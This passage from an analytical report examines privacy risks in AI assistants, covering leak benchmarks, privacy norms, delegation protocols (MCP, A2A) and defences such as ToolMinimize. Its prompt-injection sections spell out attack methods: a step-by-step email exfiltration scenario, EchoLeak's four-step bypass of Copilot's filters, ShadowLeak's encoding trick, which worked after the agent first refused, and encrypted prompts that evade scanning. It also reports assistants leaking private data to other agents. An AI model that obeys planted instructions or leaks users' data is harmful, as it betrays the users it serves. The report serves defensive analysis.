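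The average rate was 15.7% in the participants' own drafts. In the messages they chose after seeing the agent's version, it rose to 38.4% counting only people who clearly preferred the agent's reply, and to 55.0% when also counting those who thought both were good. The higher figure seems closer to real use, because an assistant's draft is the default and someone with no objection will probably send it. By that count, the number of people whose message contained something they considered harmful rose from 71 to 181.

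Many participants judged the drafts on grounds other than privacy, such as a personal tone or catchy wording. Only 28.3% fell into a group that rejected the agent's reply, gave privacy as a reason and had recognised harmful items in it. Some others rejected it, but mostly for reasons unrelated to privacy, so they avoided the leak largely by luck. Better-written drafts may make this problem worse, since good writing was one of the things that distracted people.

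The survey differed from ordinary use in several ways. Participants could not edit the agent's reply, whereas Ruth could delete one sentence and send the rest. They had also just written a reply of their own, which Zhang and colleagues think may have made them more attentive than a busy user. But the data belonged to a fictional person, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

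After somebody pointed out the harm, the share of people who raised privacy concerns about such agents rose from 15.3% to 36.7%. Among those who had noticed the leak, median trust in the agent fell from 5 to 2 on a seven-point scale.

This suggests that the assistant could present drafts better by showing a short list of the personal facts in each one, with the recipients and source of each fact. Above the email to Priya, it could display "Tells Priya that you have a cardiology appointment (from your calendar)". The study did not test such a screen, but its participants became more concerned after seeing a similar list. The list would have to come from a reliable check, because users might pay even less attention to a missing fact than they would with no list at all.

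Users who review messages before the assistant sends them can't catch information it reveals by clicking a filter on a shop's website. Review also doesn't protect users who have told the assistant to send messages without asking.

### Whose norms a benchmark uses

Calling a disclosure a leak requires a judgement about what was appropriate to share. PrivacyLens drew its norms from regulations, research and surveys, but its developers chose which sources to use and how to apply them. Users may disagree with the result.

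The table shows how much this matters in Zhang and colleagues' data. It covers the messages participants wrote themselves, before seeing the agent's version. The middle column is based on each writer's own view of what was harmful, and the last column on the benchmark's labels.

| Message | Disclosed, by the writer's standard | Disclosed, by the benchmark's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Personal update to colleagues on Slack | 42% | 57% |
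| Facebook post about a coming trip | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| Reply to a friend about a job | 3% | 5% |
| Therapist's Facebook post about a treatment | 21% | 38.5% |
| Reply to the user's mother about work | 3% | 11% |
| Book editor's Facebook post | 2% | 23% |
| Average | 15.7% | 26.5% |

The two standards give nearly the same result for the trip but very different results for the book editor. An assistant that followed the benchmark would withhold news about a forthcoming book that many participants saw no harm in sharing, though a real publisher might also want it withheld.

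The last column also provides a human comparison, which leak rates often lack. People writing for themselves disclosed an average of 26.5% of the items that PrivacyLens labels as sensitive, so a perfect score is a stricter standard than most people follow. This figure isn't comparable to GPT-4's 26%, because it measures the share of items disclosed in six scenarios, while GPT-4's is the share of several hundred cases in which anything leaked.

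One response would be to judge what an assistant shares by each user's preferences. This seems right for information about the user. If Robb were happy for any buyer to have his address, there would be no good reason for a benchmark to count sharing it as a mistake.

Learning norms only from the user is a poor solution for bystanders. Participants rated disclosures as more harmful, and agreed with each other more, when their own personal information was at stake. They were much less concerned about two cases in which someone posted other people's or professional information on social media, and on average rated some of those disclosures as harmless. One of these was the therapist's post, which gave details of a patient's recovery. The patient and most professional bodies would very likely have disagreed. An assistant that learned its norms only from its user would learn the same lack of concern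 and apply it to everyone in the mailbox.

Norms also vary between countries. In Norway, anyone can look up another taxpayer's income with the tax authority, although the taxpayer can see who looked. Many Americans would find this a serious intrusion. All of Zhang and colleagues' participants lived in the United States, so we can't tell from their ratings what an assistant in Oslo should do. When the sender and recipient live in different countries, an assistant may have to consider both countries' norms.

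A benchmark can avoid some disputes by including only norms on which people agree. *CIMemories* came close to this by relying on agreement among three simulated attitudes to privacy, although one model simulated all three. This makes the leaks it reports harder to dismiss, but it also excludes contested cases, where an assistant needs the most guidance. Zhang and colleagues raise the related concern that when research relies on language models to judge what is appropriate, one model's judgement hides the disagreement among people.

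A provider could reasonably treat general norms as defaults and let users relax them for information about themselves. The defaults would still apply to information about other people unless the user gave a specific instruction, such as "tell the restaurant about Priya's allergy".

### Withholding too much

An assistant can't simply withhold all sensitive information. If Priya is allergic to peanuts and the assistant leaves this out of the booking because it is health information, she could end up in hospital. Most failures of this kind are less serious. For example, a landlord might reject an application because the proof of income is missing, or a colleague might take offence at an unexplained cancellation.

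Shim and colleagues express the aim as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{O}\ \mathrm{Disc}(O,R)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{Util}(O)\ge\gamma.$$

Here $O$ is everything the agent sends, and $R$ is the set of sensitive records. $\mathrm{Disc}$ measures how much of $R$ the agent discloses, $\mathrm{Util}$ measures how well it completes legitimate tasks, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable level of usefulness. An agent that sends nothing has perfect privacy but fails the condition. The formula does not specify who sets $\gamma$, and the people concerned may want different values because Ruth loses out if the message is useless, while Tom is harmed if it reveals his diagnosis.

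A leak rate can therefore be misleading without a measure of usefulness. PrivacyLens also scores each message for helpfulness and reports a second leak rate for the helpful messages alone, so a model can't improve this second rate by writing empty replies. AgentDAM's record of completed tasks serves a similar purpose.

Privacy and usefulness do not always conflict. SPILLage found that agents completed more shopping tasks when somebody removed irrelevant personal information before they started, perhaps because there was less to distract them. Leaving out Tom's diagnosis doesn't make it harder to book Ruth's lunch. It is harder to decide whether to share facts that might matter, such as an allergy Priya mentioned once, two years ago. The assistant can ask Ruth, which is much less trouble than wrongly sharing the allergy or wrongly withholding it.

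## Hidden instructions in emails, invitations and documents

Anyone who knows Ruth's email address can send text that her assistant will read. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in that text, and the model follows them as if Ruth had written them. This may let the attacker choose what data the assistant sends and where it goes.

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to break its rules (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). In the attacks described here, the user is the victim and usually sees nothing unusual.

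### Why a model follows text it was only meant to read

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Some websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could change what the database did. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

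A language model has no separate channel for data, so the software around it joins the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the retrieved emails into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Markers can show where an email begins and ends, and providers train models to give the text inside less authority. But the model only learns a tendency to do this, which no software enforces, so an attacker can look for wording that gets past the training. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) adds that software can't check free-form language against a fixed format the way it can check a date or an account number.

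The difference between data and instructions is also unclear in ordinary email. Suppose Priya emails to ask for a restaurant without stairs and for a copy of the agenda to be sent to her colleague. Ruth would probably want her assistant to do both. A model that ignored every request in an email would resist this attack, but it would also ignore requests it needs to follow to arrange the lunch well. The assistant has to guess which requests Ruth would approve of, and a skilled attacker writes a request that looks like one of them.

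### How a stranger's email could redirect Ruth's assistant

One of the 40 emails that Ruth's assistant retrieved came from a stranger asking about a loft conversion. If he were an attacker, the theft could happen like this:

1. He sends an enquiry that suggests meeting for lunch. Ruth doesn't need to open it.
2. Ruth asks her assistant to arrange lunch with Priya, and its search retrieves his message.
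3. The model reads instructions that he has hidden in the message. They direct it to find health information and add it to the address of a web page he controls.
4. The model opens the page. His server records the address, which now contains Tom's diagnosis.
5. The assistant books the restaurant and tells Ruth that everything is arranged.

The stranger needs no password because he is using Ruth's authority, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem. The broad search also helps him because it has already put Tom's email in the model's working text, so the model doesn't have to look for it.

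*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four common ways of hiding such instructions from people: comments in the email's code, text styled to be invisible, encoded text and zero-width characters. Removing this hidden content before the model reads the email is worthwhile, but it doesn't help against visible instructions in an email that Ruth never reads.

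An analyst can prepare for these attacks by marking on the data flow diagram every flow that brings in text an outsider could have written. For Ruth, these flows come from her mailbox, calendar invitations, files that clients share with her, restaurant web pages and replies from the booking service.

### Willison's three conditions and Meta's Rule of Two

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users to avoid it, since nobody knows how to block every injection.

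Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted content, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. The first two match Willison's, but the third is broader because it includes actions such as deleting a calendar entry as well as sending data out. An agent that needs all three should not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

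Ruth's assistant has all three properties, and each could be removed at some cost to her:

| Property | Where it comes from | How to remove it | Cost to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Strangers' emails and restaurant web pages | Read only Priya's emails, and choose from a vetted list of restaurants | No help with enquiries from new clients |
| Private data | Her mailbox, calendar and files | Ruth types in the free days and the agenda herself | Most of the reason for having an assistant |
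| Outside communication or changes | Web searches, the booking and the email to Priya | Ruth approves the booking and the email, and the assistant can't open addresses it has made up | Two interruptions, and a less capable search |

Removing the third property seems best in the lunch example. Meta recommends a similar approach for a travel assistant, which would ask before making a reservation and visit only web addresses from trusted sources.

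Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. Ruth could name a district, and the assistant could search for restaurants there before it opened her mailbox. It would then lose internet access while it read her mail. Text from a malicious restaurant page might still be in the model's context, so Ruth would have to check the email to Priya before the assistant sent it.

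### Where the two rules are too strict or too loose

Both rules treat a property as either present or absent. A connection that can send only a time and a party size to one booking service counts as outside communication, and so does a browser that can open any page. The booking connection could leak very little, so requiring approval for every booking may be stricter than necessary. Meta acknowledges that its rule fits poorly with background processes, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. This is a considerable limitation for always-on assistants such as Muse and OpenAI's dots.

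The rules can also be too loose, because an assistant with no way to send data can still mislead its user. Mascellino describes an example from the security company Barracuda in which hidden text in an invoice email made an AI summary include a false urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who made the change would then have sent the money to the attacker.

Limiting the assistant to trusted senders depends on knowing who sent a message. Barracuda's phishing sample had the same mailbox in its "From" and "To" fields and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation-based filters. Someone could also hack Priya's account, or she could forward a stranger's email without noticing the instructions hidden in it.

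The Rule of Two applies within a session, but a memory planted in one session can affect a later session in which the assistant reads no outside content. Human approval also counts as a safeguard under the rule, although Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

The Rule of Two applies well to Matt Robb's keyboard sale, because Muse had all three properties. That combination breaks the rule, which Meta itself had published a year earlier, unless Muse's Sentinel program counts as a reliable check. An approval step would have protected Robb even though the buyer hid no instructions.

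### Three attacks from 2025

Researchers demonstrated all three of the following attacks on working products, and told the companies before they published.

| | EchoLeak | Gemini invitations | ShadowLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Google's Gemini assistants | ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with Gmail |
| Reported to the company | January 2025 | February 22, 2025 | June 18, 2025 |
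| Data at risk | Emails, files and chats that Copilot could read | Emails, meetings, location and live video | Anything in the mailbox, such as names and addresses |
| Fix | Change on Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | More confirmations, stricter handling of links and better detection, before publication in August 2025 | Fixed by early August 2025 |

**EchoLeak.** Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. It couldn't send email on its own, so a designer might have concluded that it lacked Willison's third condition. Researchers at the company Aim Security found another way out. Reddy and Gujral describe four steps:

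1. A classifier checked incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. The attackers worded their email as a normal request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed one way of writing them. The attackers used that form to put stolen data into a link's address.
3. A link still required a click, so the attackers had Copilot write it as an image. The app loaded images automatically, and requesting the image delivered the data in its address.
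4. The app loaded images only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses, including the attackers'.

The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email; she didn't have to open it. The attackers also had Copilot leave the email out of its answer, so she would have seen at most a broken image.

Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw in a real attack. Its fix reportedly included removing such links and images from outside emails before Copilot reads them, which blocks one way for data to leave. It also reportedly included an option to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some settings. That option keeps out untrusted content, but Copilot might then miss a client's email that the employee needs.

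In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. They put instructions in emails, shared documents and calendar invitations, sometimes only in the title. The instructions reached the model when the user asked about her messages or meetings. On the project's website, they list results including sending out a user's emails through her browser, finding her location and streaming video of her over Zoom. They also opened the windows in an apartment and turned on its boiler.

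In one version, the instruction took effect only after the user typed a routine phrase such as "thank you". *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) points out that this attack depends on Gemini retrieving the invitation, which may not happen even when the user asks about her calendar.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Each rating combined a score for the harm the threat could do with a score for how practical it was, which depended on factors such as the equipment and expertise an attacker would need. The researchers estimated that mitigations would reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Google's changes fit this estimate, but the ratings don't measure how often attacks succeed, with or without mitigations.

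**ShadowLeak.** The security company Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads sources and writes a report. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent read a planted email while researching the user's inbox, found an employee's name and address in another message, and sent them to Radware's server by opening a web page.

EchoLeak needed the user's app to load an image, but ShadowLeak sent the data directly from OpenAI's computers. The user saw nothing, and her employer's security software had no traffic to inspect. Radware found no restriction on which web addresses the agent could open, and says the same method would work with other connectors, including shared files, calendar invitations and Teams messages.

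Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. Later versions worked some of the time, and the final version worked in every repeated test. It had the model encode the personal details before sending them, which disguised them from the software that carried out the request. This result covers only one refined attack on one product before the fix, but it shows how far persistent attackers can improve on an attack that a model initially refuses.

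### Comparable cases in 2026

Researchers kept finding similar flaws in 2026. In January, Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) described an attack developed by the security firm Varonis that took a user's name, location and details from her Copilot chat history. The user had to click a link, but the attack continued after she closed the chat. Microsoft fixed the flaw.

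In June, researchers disclosed another one-click attack, SearchLeak, on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) lists emails, stored files and one-time login codes among the data at risk. The codes are especially dangerous because a thief may be able to use one to get into another account. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious links could easily miss it.

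In an attack on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, the researcher Rony Utevsky put encrypted instructions on a web page along with the key. A filter scanning the page would find only meaningless characters, but Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page, then sent the user's chats and other personal information to an outside address. In August, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data, although its maker had known about the flaw since June.

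On December 3, the team behind EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as zero-click, meaning that the victim does not have to click on anything. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains how the data got out:

- Copilot put it in an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched.
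- Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's own background software later followed the link.
- Copilot ran code that sent the data out, despite restrictions that should have cut the code off from the network.

Microsoft patched these flaws between September 17 and November 15. The researchers complained that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their complaint seems fair, because Microsoft had closed the earlier routes for leaking data while adding features that created new ones. An analyst should recheck the three conditions whenever an assistant gains a feature, even one that seems harmless, such as saving a document.

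Criminals have also started using prompt injection. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that they are developing tools to target AI agents. Barracuda's October analysis describes a real phishing campaign in which each email contained a lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant might describe it as urgent and persuade her to open it.

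Legitimate companies, not just criminals, can plant instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company sent agents prompts seeking local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of its measures against abuse, and it says it will stop sending them. An assistant therefore can't treat content as safe just because it comes from a well-known company.

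### Whether anyone has suffered real losses

At least one attack in 2026 reached real users. In February, someone published a version of Cline, an AI coding tool, that had been altered to install another agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Shortly before the attack, the security researcher Adnan Khan had shown that an outsider could put instructions in the title of a bug report, hijack the model that sorted Cline's reports, and then reach the credentials for publishing new versions. The attacker apparently used this method. The known damage was limited because the installed agent was not malicious, but the attacker could have installed malicious software instead.

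There is much less evidence of stolen mail or money. Cato says it knows of no real attacks using the ReLeak flaws, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign it reported was. Victims may not know they were attacked, since ShadowLeak left no trace on the user's computer and EchoLeak concealed which email was responsible. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that there were none. A provider is better placed to find out, because it has logs of the pages its agents opened.

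### Measured success rates

Some providers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave results for attackers who adapted their attempts to the model. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a coding test, none of the attacks worked.

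This contrast suggests that one figure can't describe a model's resistance in every setting. Ruth's assistant reads web pages and email from strangers, so the coding result is weak evidence of her risk. Anthropic has released several newer models since then, and they may be more resistant.

A defence also tends to look stronger before anyone has tried to defeat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. In the poisoned-memory tests described earlier, attackers who adapted to a warning also did better against GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, though they still failed most of the time.

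Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Blocking 95% is still better than blocking none, and people do use imperfect spam filters. But a successful injection can send out the contents of a mailbox without any action by the user, while spam that gets through usually works only if the recipient makes a mistake.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

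The formula for repeated leaks from memory, $1-(1-p)^n$, also applies to repeated attacks. If each malicious message succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.1% and an attacker makes $n$ = 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63%. A campaign of 1,000 emails is small, since email costs almost nothing to send.

If Ruth's assistant reads three such messages in a year, her risk is about 0.3%. But an attacker who sends one message to each of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of reaching at least one person's data, and may not care whose. A provider with millions of users has to consider the attacker's chance of success across all of them.

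The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. We can check this against Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports how often at least one attack succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a test from the security company Gray Swan. The last column applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
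|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close for 10 attempts but far too high for 100, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks almost always fail in a third of situations, extra attempts there rarely help, though they keep succeeding elsewhere. Averaging easy and hard cases into one value of $p$ therefore exaggerates the chance of at least one success.

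Repeating the same message can exaggerate it further. In an extreme case, one wording in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while one who tries all 1,000 is certain to succeed.

Counting each malicious invitation as a separate attempt can be misleading. The invitations pose no danger until the assistant reads them, and a single question about next week's meetings might lead it to retrieve several at once.

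The formula can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failure. Radware's early emails did not work, but each one helped it to write the next. An attacker with an account on the same service can practise on his own mailbox until a message works, then send it to Ruth. The first malicious email she receives may therefore be far more likely to succeed than an average success rate suggests.

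The average number of successful attacks, $np$, is the same whether or not the attacks succeed independently. If assistants read a million malicious messages with an average success rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 should succeed. But the successes are likely to cluster, because many users share the same model and surrounding software, so a message that works on one assistant will probably work on many others until the provider fixes the flaw. A provider could go months without a theft and then have thousands in a day.

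## Passing the task on to tools and other agents

Services that receive data from an assistant often pass it on again. This creates a delegation chain, the sequence of tools and agents that a task and its data move through.

Suppose Ruth's assistant books Wednesday's lunch through a booking service. Priya, who is allergic to peanuts, now has an assistant of her own that handles her invitations. The booking and the message to Priya then form two branches:

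| Hop | What it carries | What the recipient needs | Whose privacy terms apply | Can Ruth see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's assistant to the booking service | Ruth's name and number, the time, a party of two, and a note that this is a business lunch with Priya, a client with a peanut allergy | The same, without Priya's name or the business relationship | The booking company's | Perhaps, in an approval prompt or log |
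| Booking service to the restaurant | The whole booking | The same as above | The restaurant's | No |
| Restaurant to a company that texts reminders | The whole booking | Ruth's number and the time | Those in its contract with the restaurant | No |
| Ruth's assistant to Priya's assistant | The time, the place, the agenda and a summary of how it chose them | The time, the place and the agenda | Priya's provider's | Perhaps |
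| Priya's assistant to her calendar | The invitation, with the summary in its description | The time and place | The calendar company's | No |
| Priya's assistant to a taxi app | Two addresses, a time and "lunch with her architect" | Two addresses and a time | The taxi company's | No |

Ruth can see at most the first hop of each branch, and her provider's promises don't bind anyone further along. In this example, an unnecessary detail also tends to reach the end of the chain, because each party forwards the record it received. The summary is the worst case, because if it says that Ruth has a cardiology appointment on Thursday, that detail ends up in Priya's calendar, where Priya's colleagues may be able to read it.

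Some tools deserve more attention than others. For each tool, *ToolPrivacyBench* takes the fields that the tool should not receive and calculates the share that the agent sent anyway. According to the paper, over-disclosure often concentrates in ticketing tools, notification channels, shared notes and team handoffs. The booking note and calendar description in Ruth's chain are similar, since both accept free text and several people may read them.

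### How the Model Context Protocol carries data

Many assistants reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, describes the exchange:

1. A server publishes a list of tools. Each has a name, a description and a schema, which defines the fields the tool accepts and marks some as required.
2. The model chooses a tool and fills in the fields.
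3. The software around the model sends the server the tool's name and these arguments.
4. The server returns a result, which the model reads.

A server that needs more input to finish can ask for it instead of returning a result. A Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement explains that servers may do this only while handling a request, so a user never gets an unprompted question. The restaurant could use this to confirm a deposit or to ask for details that weren't in its schema.

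The specification leaves the main privacy decisions to developers. It says that applications "SHOULD" show users a tool's inputs before sending them, and that users should be able to refuse the call. In a technical standard, "should" marks a recommendation, so an app can skip both steps and still comply. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification from the previous November stated a firmer principle, that apps must obtain explicit consent before exposing a user's data to servers. It does not specify whether one click when Ruth first connects the booking service covers every later call.

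MCP also lacks standard privacy labels. *ToolMinimize* proposes adding one to each argument, and a way for the sender and recipient to agree on how long the recipient may keep the data.

### How agents delegate to other agents

Ruth's assistant might contact Priya's through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard that Google introduced in April 2025 and transferred to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2ABreak* (2026) describes how a client agent finds a remote agent, proves its identity and delegates a task over an encrypted connection. The remote agent may pause to ask for more information.

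The Agentic AI Foundation lists four things that A2A standardises. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task has an identifier, a state and a history. A message carries text, files, links or structured data. An artifact is whatever the task produces. The remote agent's tools, memory and plans stay hidden.

Companies like this secrecy because they can cooperate without revealing how their agents work. But it also means Ruth's assistant can't find out that Priya's assistant will copy the summary into a calendar. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) warns that the same secrecy makes it harder to verify what an agent did or decide who is liable, and that A2A alone doesn't guarantee adequate audit trails. The agent card is little help unless its publisher has signed it, and the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card "a suggestion".

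Zhang and colleagues observed in 2025 that MCP and A2A mainly deal with authentication, network transport and authorisation. These help a message reach the right agent, but they don't determine whether the message should mention cardiology. Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about* (2025) criticised A2A's specification for having no privacy fields, only a closing line telling developers to obey privacy law and minimise sensitive data. A2A has since added support for extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) examined the four official examples and found that none addressed governance.

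Elshout (2026), in *Privacy Threats in MCP and A2A*, applied LINDDUN to a fraud detection system that uses both standards. The analysis, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists 54 threats across 18 data flows and attributes four of them to the standards themselves:

- MCP sessions linked every tool call about the same person.
- An agent that queries several data stores through MCP receives all the full responses, which together form a more sensitive profile than any one store holds.
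- A2A leaves a record of each task on both sides, and neither side can delete the other's copy.
- A2A passes the full context of a task to the receiving agent by default.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, which weakens the first finding. But a server can still link calls by issuing an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, for the model to include in later ones. Developers can reduce the fourth threat by writing shorter messages, though A2A doesn't require this.

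Elshout concludes that the severity of a threat depends less on which standard is used than on whether data passes between organisations. Seven specialists considered the main threats realistic, but they all worked at the company where Elshout was an intern. The conclusion is still plausible for Ruth, since nearly every hop in her chain passes data from one organisation to another.

Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, suggest explicit consent, short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, and a direct channel between the user and a service, which would let Ruth pay a deposit without any agent handling her card number. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) concludes from experiments with longer chains that agents should be able to verify where a permission originated, and that each hop should narrow it. Both proposals limit what an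 agent may do, but someone still has to remove unnecessary details from the messages.

### Five threats and three adversaries

*ToolMinimize*, published in August 2026, is an attempt to remove those details automatically. Its threat model covers the hops from an agent to a tool and from one agent to another:

| Threat | How it happens | Example from Ruth's lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Over-sharing in tool calls | The model includes details that the tool doesn't need | The booking note names Priya |
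| Exfiltration by a tool's operator | The operator keeps, analyses or sells data it received legitimately | The booking company records who has lunch with whom |
| Aggregation across tools | Someone combines fragments from several calls | One company runs the booking service and the map search, and connects Ruth to the hospital |
| Privacy loss along the chain | A handoff includes the whole conversation, and the next agent has a weaker privacy policy | Priya's assistant receives the summary |
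| Over-forwarding of context | An agent receives more than its part of the task requires and may pass it to its own tools | The taxi app learns that Priya is meeting her architect |

The paper considers three kinds of adversary, none of which has to break into a system. Semi-honest tool operators are honest but curious, like the provider discussed earlier. Network observers read tool calls in transit, for example through a company proxy that decrypts employees' traffic. Multi-tool aggregators match data from different calls in the same session to build a profile. The threat model excludes prompt injection and malicious model providers.

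MCP lets a server ask for particular arguments to appear in a message's headers, so that network equipment can route the message without reading its body. This can also make the arguments easier for a network observer to read. The specification advises developers not to expose passwords or personal data this way.

### Rewriting a tool call before it leaves

ToolMinimize runs between the agent and its tools. In the paper's main example, a user asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. The model sends the weather service the centre's full name and address. ToolMinimize intercepts the call and processes it in four stages:

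1. **Classify.** It finds the name of the centre, which implies an illness, as well as a street address and a postcode.
2. **Score.** It calculates how much unnecessary personal data the call would expose.
3. **Analyse.** It determines that the service requires a location but needs only the city.
4. **Rewrite.** It replaces the address with "New York, NY".

The score is the call's privacy cost:

$$PC=\sum_j S(p_j)\,E(f)\,N(p_j,f)$$

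For each personal item $p_j$, $S$ is its sensitivity from 1 to 4. $E$ depends on who runs the server $f$, and ranges from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data protection contract. $N$ is 1 if the item is unnecessary and 0 if the tool needs it. The cancer centre scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, so the original call scores 10 and the rewritten call scores 0.

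ToolMinimize can also delete an optional field, substitute a placeholder or shorten a value such as a set of coordinates. In an optional check, a language model classifies each item as essential to the task or not. ToolMinimize can then remove one sentence from an email instead of treating the whole text as necessary.

| Test | Reduction in privacy cost |
|---|---|
| 307 tool calls written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B | 81% to 92%, depending on the model |
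| The same three models, with the extra check | 85% to 96% |
| Tools from 25 public MCP servers | 79% |
| 50 scenarios in the style of PrivacyLens | 89% |
| 15 scenarios in which one agent delegates to another | 100% |

These percentages cover only the personal data that ToolMinimize detected. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and adding language-processing software raised this to 73.9%. Anything it missed went to the tool unchanged, so the true reduction is smaller.

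The paper also reports that all 307 rewritten calls remained valid, meaning only that they fitted the schema and kept every field marked as necessary. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against simulated tools, 16 produced an equivalent result. The other four involved maps, where ToolMinimize had removed an address needed for directions. On the PrivacyLens-style scenarios, only 60% of the rewritten calls met even the weaker standard of validity.

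Without guidance from a tool's developer, ToolMinimize treats required fields as necessary and deletes optional fields that contain personal data. This could harm Priya. A booking tool's notes field is usually optional, so ToolMinimize would probably delete her allergy along with the business relationship. Developers can prevent this by marking the data their tools need, which the researchers estimate takes 5 to 15 minutes per tool.

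Rewriting a request also protects little when the sensitive fact is the request itself. A mapping tool, for example, needs the address of a rehabilitation centre to give directions there. In the researchers' initial tests, privacy instructions never stopped the over-sharing in a request for such directions, or in searches about addiction, child custody, bankruptcy and clinics for sexually transmitted infections.

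### When the other agent asks for more

Unlike a booking tool, which receives one set of arguments, another agent can hold a conversation. Priya's assistant might ask what Ruth is doing on Thursday so that it can avoid a clash next time. The request sounds reasonable, and it contains no hidden instructions for a filter to find.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tests how well assistants handle other agents' requests for private information. The benchmark covers three domains (travel, real estate and insurance) and has 12 fictional users with emails, calendars, and medical and financial records. An assistant plans something for the user, such as a home purchase, by negotiating with a service provider's agent. That agent does its real job while trying to extract a particular private fact, and gives a plausible reason for asking. These requests typically came in the second or third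 turn, once the two agents were cooperating.

The 611 privacy attacks target three kinds of data: data unrelated to the task, data that is related but private, and data that the provider needs only in a less detailed form. For example, an estate agent needs to know that a couple wants a room for visiting family, but not that the wife's parents come from Vancouver every month. An attack succeeded if the assistant revealed the private details.

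All seven models took the travel test:

| Model | Successful privacy attacks | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 83% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The table broadly supports this, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaked in far fewer cases than GPT-5 while completing nearly as much of the plan. A useful assistant therefore doesn't have to leak as much as GPT-5 did.

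Assistants were worst at giving a less detailed answer. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on useful data succeeded 91% of the time in real estate and 94% in insurance. Attacks on unrelated data succeeded less often, but still in 72% of real estate cases and 58% of insurance cases. Claude revealed health data in 96% of the relevant insurance attacks but only 50% of those in real estate, probably because questions about health sound normal from an insurer.

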